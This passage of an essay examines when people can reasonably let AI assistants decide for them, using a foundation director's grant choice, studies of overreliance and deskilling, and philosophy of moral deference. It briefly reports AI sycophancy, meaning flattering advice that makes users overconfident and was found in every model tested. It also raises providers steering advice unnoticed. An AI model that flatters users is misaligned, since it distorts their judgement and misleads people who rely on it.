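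### What the two studies can't establish

Two of the four people who wrote *Who's in Charge?* work for Anthropic, so they were studying their own company's product. Claude models also did the rating. More than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and one level separates a severe case from a moderate one. The study reports several results that are awkward for Anthropic, and it includes the prompts so that other companies can repeat the analysis. But outsiders can't read the conversations to check the results.

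Anthropic has since given outsiders a larger role. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), three outside groups chose their own questions for the company's analysis tool and received summaries of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic had no right to block inconvenient findings, but it still ran the tool and reviewed the results before sharing them.

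The same document warns that the summaries Claude writes for the tool sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. Sharma and colleagues used an earlier version of this method to describe people's delusions and regrets, so those descriptions may be more dramatic than the conversations were. The percentages are less likely to be exaggerated, because they come from separate ratings that allowed the answer "none".

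*LLMs as Oracles* is limited by its sample of donors, 52 English-speaking Americans who already used AI for personal matters, and by its classifier, which gave each message a single role even if it contained several requests. Neither study necessarily describes the general public.

More importantly, neither measured whether anyone's life went worse. Cheng and colleagues recorded questions, and Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately and couldn't see what happened afterwards. Anthropic says its study of personal guidance has the same limit, since a transcript can't show whether the advice changed someone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. About 22 per cent of the people in that study mentioned seeking support elsewhere too.

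Answering this question would require following people over time and comparing them with others who didn't get the advice. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use. Neither found a clear long-term benefit for well-being, but this doesn't show that AI use is harmful.

### Whether people lose the skill of judging

Someone who always asks an AI for a verdict gets less practice at reaching her own. This harm would develop more slowly than the harm from sending a message she later regrets, and she might not notice it.

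Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who use satellite navigation may forget how to navigate by the stars without becoming any less able to live by their values. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that language models differ from calculators, which are very reliable and replace one narrow skill. Language models make mistakes, and people use them for reasoning, writing and judgement. If those abilities weakened together, people would be less able to notice when the model was wrong. This worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence that this is happening.

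The study with the closest design is *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people three times and concluded that their skills had eroded. The share who considered AI normal for regular work rose from 19.0 to 65.2 per cent. By the third survey, people consulted AI on 74.0 per cent of difficult problems, and many doubted that they could solve complex ones alone or check the AI's answers. But more frequent use of AI isn't evidence that people have become worse at working without it, and their doubts may accurately reflect how hard the problems are. To establish a loss of skill, the researchers would need to compare how well the same people solved problems unaided at the beginning and the end.

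Other studies compare heavy and light users at a single point in time. According to a review in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), heavier users tend to score lower on critical thinking, but this doesn't establish that their skills have declined. People who dislike difficult thinking may use AI more.

The same review describes an OECD synthesis of studies that gave people AI and then took it away. In several, people did better while they had access to AI but had no advantage once they lost it, and sometimes did worse. This is better evidence that help from AI may teach people little. But it still concerns performance on set tasks, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) acknowledges that there is little evidence on how gradual harms affect individuals.

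The best-known evidence from working life comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in bowel examinations to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before they began using AI routinely and 22.4 per cent afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results and the objections.

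If this reflects a real loss of skill, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Doctors did not find significantly fewer adenomas per examination or detect significantly fewer advanced growths, which is hard to explain if they had become less skilled. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a later prospective trial on the same question by Pedersen and colleagues.

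Even a conclusive result about adenomas would be weak evidence about the director's skill. A growth is either there or not, and a doctor can practise on thousands of scans with known answers. Deciding how much a promise to donors should count against the suffering of hens involves noticing what matters, imagining how other people will see the decision and living with the result.

Researchers could test that too by giving one group an assistant that answers with verdicts and another group one that lays out considerations. After six months, everyone would work through new dilemmas alone. The researchers could then compare how many important considerations each group noticed, and ask people a month later whether they still stood by their choices. They could also use the classifier from *LLMs as Oracles* to check whether the two groups had used their assistants differently during the six months.

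## When delegating a decision to an AI is reasonable

People lose many skills because somebody else does the work for them, and they are often better off. An airline passenger who insisted on choosing the altitude would endanger everyone on board. If a system decides better than a person by that person's own standards, refusing to use it leads to worse decisions. For example, if the director insists on checking the 100 grant applications herself, ten more applicants get a wrong answer than if she follows the assistant.

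Delegating can also be reasonable because attention is scarce. Suppose an hour spent comparing flights saves the foundation an average of $20 over the assistant's choice. If an hour of the director's time is worth $60, the foundation loses an average of $40 each time she does the comparison herself. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, similarly argues that it is rational to stop searching for any kind of option once a better one would probably not be worth the effort of finding it, so someone can reasonably pick from an assistant's short list without knowing whether it includes the best option.

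### Four conditions

The comparison with pilots and doctors leaves out that examiners have tested them, employers keep records of their results, and courts can hold them liable. Delegating to an AI system requires some substitute for these safeguards. The system should have a track record in the kind of decision at hand and accurate information about the user's goals. The user should be able to notice and reverse its errors, and nobody who controls the system should gain from steering her. The director's three tasks differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

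| Condition | Checking eligibility | Forecasting the hen campaign | Choosing the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Yes, once she has checked a sample | Only on other kinds of question | None that anyone can score |
| Knows her aims | Yes, the law sets the rules | Yes, if the question is precise | Partly |
| Errors show up and she can reverse them | Often | They show up in 2028, after the money has gone | Hardly ever |
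| No conflict of interest | Probably | Probably | Depends on who runs the assistant |

"Often" in the first column doesn't show that applicants will complain if the assistant wrongly rejects them but not if it wrongly accepts them. She should therefore mostly check the acceptances.

It can be reasonable to delegate a decision that only partly meets the conditions. An AI's poor track record matters little if a mistake would only waste an evening, but decisions where a mistake would be permanent may require more than a good track record.

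### Easy choices

Villiger sorts choices by whether a person's own values can settle them. He assumes an AI free of bias whose accuracy the user can roughly judge. This assumption makes his conclusions in favour of delegation optimistic, but it strengthens his conclusions against it, because a real system is unlikely to succeed where an ideal one fails.

A choice is easy, in his sense, if the person could in principle rank every option by expected value, however long that took. AI can speed up the ranking and make the probabilities more accurate. One of his examples is choosing a film from a streaming service with thousands of titles. The viewer can test the recommendations by sometimes searching for longer. If she usually finds nothing better than the recommended film, she was right to take the recommendation. She can also stop watching if the film is bad.

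Even this choice doesn't fully meet the conditions. Villiger discusses the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's point that a recommender can become more accurate by changing people's tastes to fit its predictions. People tend to grow fond of what they see often. A viewer who keeps accepting mediocre thrillers may come to like thrillers, and the system's recommendations will then suit her more often even though it hasn't become better at choosing films. The service may also profit from steering her towards films that are cheap for it to show.

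People's choices are harder to predict when the options are less alike. It is fairly easy to predict which of two films someone will prefer, but harder to predict whether they would rather watch a film or clean the bathroom, because there is little data on people making that choice. Choosing between a health programme and a hen campaign is more like choosing between the film and the bathroom.

### Hard choices

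Some choices stay difficult even with all the relevant information. Villiger's example is someone deciding whether to become a physician or a philosopher. Neither career is better for her, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for physicians would settle the matter, but it doesn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning that they are comparable in value overall but very different in kind.

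According to Chang, a person can then drift into one option or commit to it by deciding what she wants to stand for. If she drifts, an AI can help by acting as a coin toss. If she wants to commit, it can suggest reasons, which become her own if she recognises and adopts them. Villiger thinks that simply doing what ChatGPT says would not count as committing, because she would be acting on a text rather than a reason.

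Suppose an assistant tells the student that she seems to want responsibility for other people's well-being. She recognises herself in this and applies to medical school. If she had begun by saying how much she enjoyed seminars, the assistant might have told her something equally appealing about the pursuit of truth, and she might have recognised herself in that. If the careers are on a par, no harm is done, since she could rationally commit to either. But a choice can also feel hard because the person choosing lacks some relevant fact, and the student can't easily tell whether that is true of hers. She should spend a week following a doctor around before she concludes that only commitment can settle it.

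AI systems can easily mistake hard choices for easy ones. If tennis and football are on a par for someone and she commits to tennis, she will choose tennis again next time, just as she would if she had always preferred it. A system that learns from her behaviour can't distinguish the two cases. Villiger suggests programming assistants to flag possible parity, for instance when the values at stake differ in kind and neither option is better in every respect. The director's grants fit that description. If she considers them to be on a par, the health programme's lead of ten units shouldn't decide between them.

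### Transformative choices

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls a choice transformative if it leads to an experience that the person can't properly imagine beforehand and that may change what she values. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Someone who enjoys parties can't know what having a child will be like, or whether she will still want to go to parties.

An assistant could predict how much a woman without children would like parenthood from the reports of similar people. Villiger objects that such a prediction reflects their values rather than hers. Adding her diary, her messages and the number of baby videos she watches doesn't help much, because the assistant can't predict anything from them without a generalisation such as "people who watch more baby videos enjoy parenthood more". The assistant could instead look for patterns in her own past, but she has never been a parent, so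 it would only find patterns in experiences other than parenthood. Villiger also doubts that talking to a simulated version of herself as a parent would be any better than talking to a real parent who used to be like her.

Even perfect predictions would leave a question open. Suppose that by her present values, staying childless is worth 60 and parenthood 40, while by the values she would have as a parent, they are worth 30 and 80. If *w* is the weight she gives to her future values, parenthood is the better choice when

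40(1 − *w*) + 80*w* > 60(1 − *w*) + 30*w*

which means when *w* is above 2/7, or about 0.29. No data about parents can tell her what *w* should be.

Villiger's conclusion that AI can't make transformative choices, such as whether to have a child, rational seems too strong. He accepts that ordinary rational choices involve some ignorance. If nine in ten people very like a woman considering a child regretted having one, she would have a reason to hesitate, even though the regret was theirs. His argument works better against letting an AI make the choice for her. The AI has no record of her reactions to anything similar and no way to determine which of her present and future aims to serve, and she can't reverse the decision once she has the child.

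### Deferring on moral questions

The director's grant is also difficult because she doesn't know whether hens matter. Many philosophers think people shouldn't settle questions like this by taking someone's word for it. Nobody minds if the director relies solely on a physicist's word that the atmosphere scatters light, but something seems to be missing if she relies solely on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Sarah McGrath discussed this puzzle in 2009.

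Alison Hills argues that someone who defers on a moral question lacks moral understanding. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) summarises this argument and several related ones. Someone who knows only that stealing from a friend is wrong will struggle with a new case, such as borrowing without asking, whereas someone who understands why it is wrong can work out the answer. Robert Howell adds that a person who becomes vegan on a philosopher's say-so may behave well without developing the character that would make her do so unprompted. Iskra Fileva thinks the main problem in many cases of deference, though not all, is that communities work out their moral views together and people who defer rely on everyone else to do the thinking.

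Defenders of moral deference, such as Paulina Sliwa, reply that people often have good reason to ask someone else, for instance when they know self-interest is biasing their judgement. Whether the director gets the answer right also matters to the hens, and her moral growth is a poor excuse for getting it wrong. She could defer today and try to understand the reasons later.

These replies are convincing when she can identify an adviser with better judgement than her own. That is hard with people and harder with AI, because tests of moral competence mostly compare models' answers with human opinion, which can't show that a model is right where people disagree. She has better grounds to defer to an AI on the campaign's chance of success than on the moral status of hens. She might still reasonably defer on a moral question where most people agree and she has a personal stake, such as whether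 to give the grant to her brother's charity.

Landes and colleagues propose that AI should inspire people instead of acting as an authority. Their example is a biologist whose colleague jokes, as he always does, that she has messed up her statistics. The joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a mistake. He didn't know about it, so what she learns doesn't depend on his expertise. They infer that people can learn moral truths from AI in the same way, without needing to know whether it is an expert.

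This is too optimistic. The biologist could check her statistics, but a bad moral argument can feel like an insight, and no calculation in a spreadsheet will correct it. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice persuaded more students when the AI could argue for it. People who reason for themselves still depend on how good their starting considerations are.

### Advisers, Socratic assistants and digital twins

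In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser. The user chooses her values within limits set by moral experts, and the system gathers the relevant facts and recommends the action that fits them. It can also warn her about biases. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that questions the user and points out factual errors, unclear concepts and faulty inferences, without starting from a fixed list of values.

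Landes and colleagues prefer the Socratic design. They object that the adviser never makes people question the values they entered, and that users may feel they have done their moral work once they have set it up. They also argue that someone who had only followed the adviser's recommendations would be no better at judging than before if they lost access to it.

Some people need facts more than questions. A donor who is sure of her values but doesn't know how a charity spends its money will learn little from an assistant that only asks her questions. Questions also don't always leave the judgement to the user. An assistant that asks "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is close to telling the user to order the pizza.

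*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) criticises both designs, although Giubilini and Savulescu co-wrote it. It argues that people's values change with experience and that people often don't know their values until they have acted. But the adviser works from whatever values the user last entered. The Socratic assistant relies on introspection, and its emphasis on rigorous argument may leave too little room for emotion.

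Their alternative is iSAGE, a hypothetical language model trained on a person's writings. The person would choose the material, which could include reflections on ethical topics, social media posts and records of conversations about dilemmas. The system would infer their values and how these have changed. It might help an environmentalist decide whether to fly home to her family by showing her whether the environment or her family has mattered more in her life. Its designers say its feasibility is uncertain.

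| Design | What the director supplies | What she gets | Main weakness for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Her values and their weights | A recommended grant, with the relevant facts | Takes her 0.6 for granted |
| Socratic assistant | Her reasons | Questions and objections | May never reach an answer |
| iSAGE | Her letters, notes and past decisions | An account of what she has valued so far | Past grants may not reflect her values |

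The last weakness could be serious, because if the director has always funded health at her donors' request, a model trained on her record might predict that she cares little about animals. Villiger's objection to personalised predictions also applies, since her old letters can't contain her view of a problem she has never faced. For this grant, she could use the adviser's method to collect the facts and the Socratic method to test her 0.6. She could then use a system like iSAGE to find where her present view differs from her earlier ones, and treat any difference as something to explain rather than as an error.

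### Explanation and responsibility

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that a conscientious human judge often can't give an explanation that matches how the decision was actually made. People want such explanations in law, and a common argument against letting machines decide is that they can't provide them.

In Cox's invented case, a self-driving car is speeding out of control towards a crowded junction. A passer-by hacks into it and makes it turn, and the car hits a cyclist, who sues. The judge is evenly split between two legal theories. Under one, the cyclist should win, because nobody may use a person as a mere means to save others. Under the other, public necessity is a complete defence. Each theory implies that ruling the other way would be obviously wrong. Since neither ruling looks better to him, the judge can rationally flip a coin. But he can't rationally say so in his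 written opinion, because a ruling based on a coin toss would be wrong under both theories. He therefore publishes the winning theory's reasons, which are not the reasons he acted on. Cox argues that the same mismatch arises in less evenly balanced cases.

This is a good reply to the claim that human judges always explain themselves fully. It matters less to the director, because she can tell her board that she was unsure and how she resolved the doubt. Explanation is also only part of responsibility. If she delegates the grant, telling the donors "the assistant chose it" explains how the decision was made but doesn't justify it. She is still answerable for delegating, and can defend that choice by pointing to the assistant's record and her own checks. Ronald Howard's principle that people may delegate decisions about their own risks gives her limited support, because the money came from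 donors and the consequences fall on patients and hens.

Cox also criticises the argument that people are entitled only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. That argument depends on somebody knowing what "better" means. If programmers are unsure and build in the theory they think is most likely, they repeat the mistake of My Favourite Theory by ignoring what is at stake if another theory is right.

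She would rather ask how much to decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice. Her comparison is with ordering from a set menu, following a diet or choosing each dish separately. The scope can change the answer, as lawyers know from courts where several judges vote. The same thing can happen to one person. Suppose the director should fund the campaign only if hens matter enough and the foundation may spend this money on them, and she has equal credence in three views:

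| View | Do hens matter enough? | May the foundation spend this money on them? | Fund the campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

If an assistant settles each issue separately, it answers yes to both, each with a probability of two thirds, and so recommends the campaign. If it settles the whole decision at once, the probability that she should fund the campaign is only one third.

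Cox gives no general rule for choosing the scope. A self-driving car needs rules in advance because there is no time to deliberate in a crash, while courts exist partly to confront hard cases one at a time. On that reasoning, the director could delegate a year's eligibility checks but should weigh hens against people grant by grant, since each new case may reveal a doubt she hadn't noticed. Cox thinks language models can be useful for discussing such cases and pointing out where a judge's principles conflict, but warns that flattery could make the judge overconfident.

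### When many people ask the same system

Delegating a decision can be reasonable for each person and still cause problems when millions do it. Suppose 1,000 foundations each face a similar choice, and any adviser has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their advisers err independently, about 200 foundations choose badly and the rest can learn from them. If they all follow one system, the expected number of bad choices is still 200, but there is a 20 per cent chance that all 1,000 choose badly, leaving no foundation with a better choice for the others to learn from.

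Some evidence suggests that AI advice makes people more alike. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, an ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Models' explanations of moral judgements also draw on a narrower range of values than people's do. Neither finding shows that a whole society's choices are converging, and some convergence is welcome if it comes from better information.

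Companies that run widely used systems also gain influence. If ten million people ask an assistant where to donate and a change in its instructions sways one in a hundred, the change redirects 100,000 donations. No single donor could detect this, because each recommendation would look reasonable. Meeting the condition that users can notice errors therefore requires someone who can compare answers across many users.

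*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a broader danger. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, cooperation and attention. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would need people less, and people would lose the means to correct them, even if no AI tried to seize power. Competition could make this hard to stop, since a firm or government that kept people in charge might fall behind one that didn't.

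This argument is theoretical, and it depends on how much institutions behave well because they need people. Laws and elections might still protect people who were no longer economically useful, but those protections also rely on citizens who can form their own judgements. This strengthens Fileva's point about deference. One director who defers to an assistant changes almost nothing, but if everyone defers, nobody does the thinking that the rest rely on.

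Using several systems would help with some of this. If the 1,000 foundations were spread over five systems with independent errors, the chance that all of them went wrong together would fall from 20 per cent to 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. The errors of real systems are less independent, because developers train them on similar data and copy each other's methods. Switching between systems would not remove sycophancy, since Conlon and Schwardmann found it in every model they tested.

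Personalised systems could preserve differences between people, since an iSAGE trained on the chair's letters should give different advice from one trained on the director's. Giubilini and colleagues suggest running iSAGE on the user's own device, which would protect her privacy and make it harder for a company to alter its advice unnoticed. But the chair's and director's versions might still be built on the same underlying model and share its mistakes about charities. A personal model could also keep its user close to her old opinions. Researchers could measure how well variety protects against shared mistakes by putting the same questions to several systems and, once the answers are known, counting how often the systems were wrong together.
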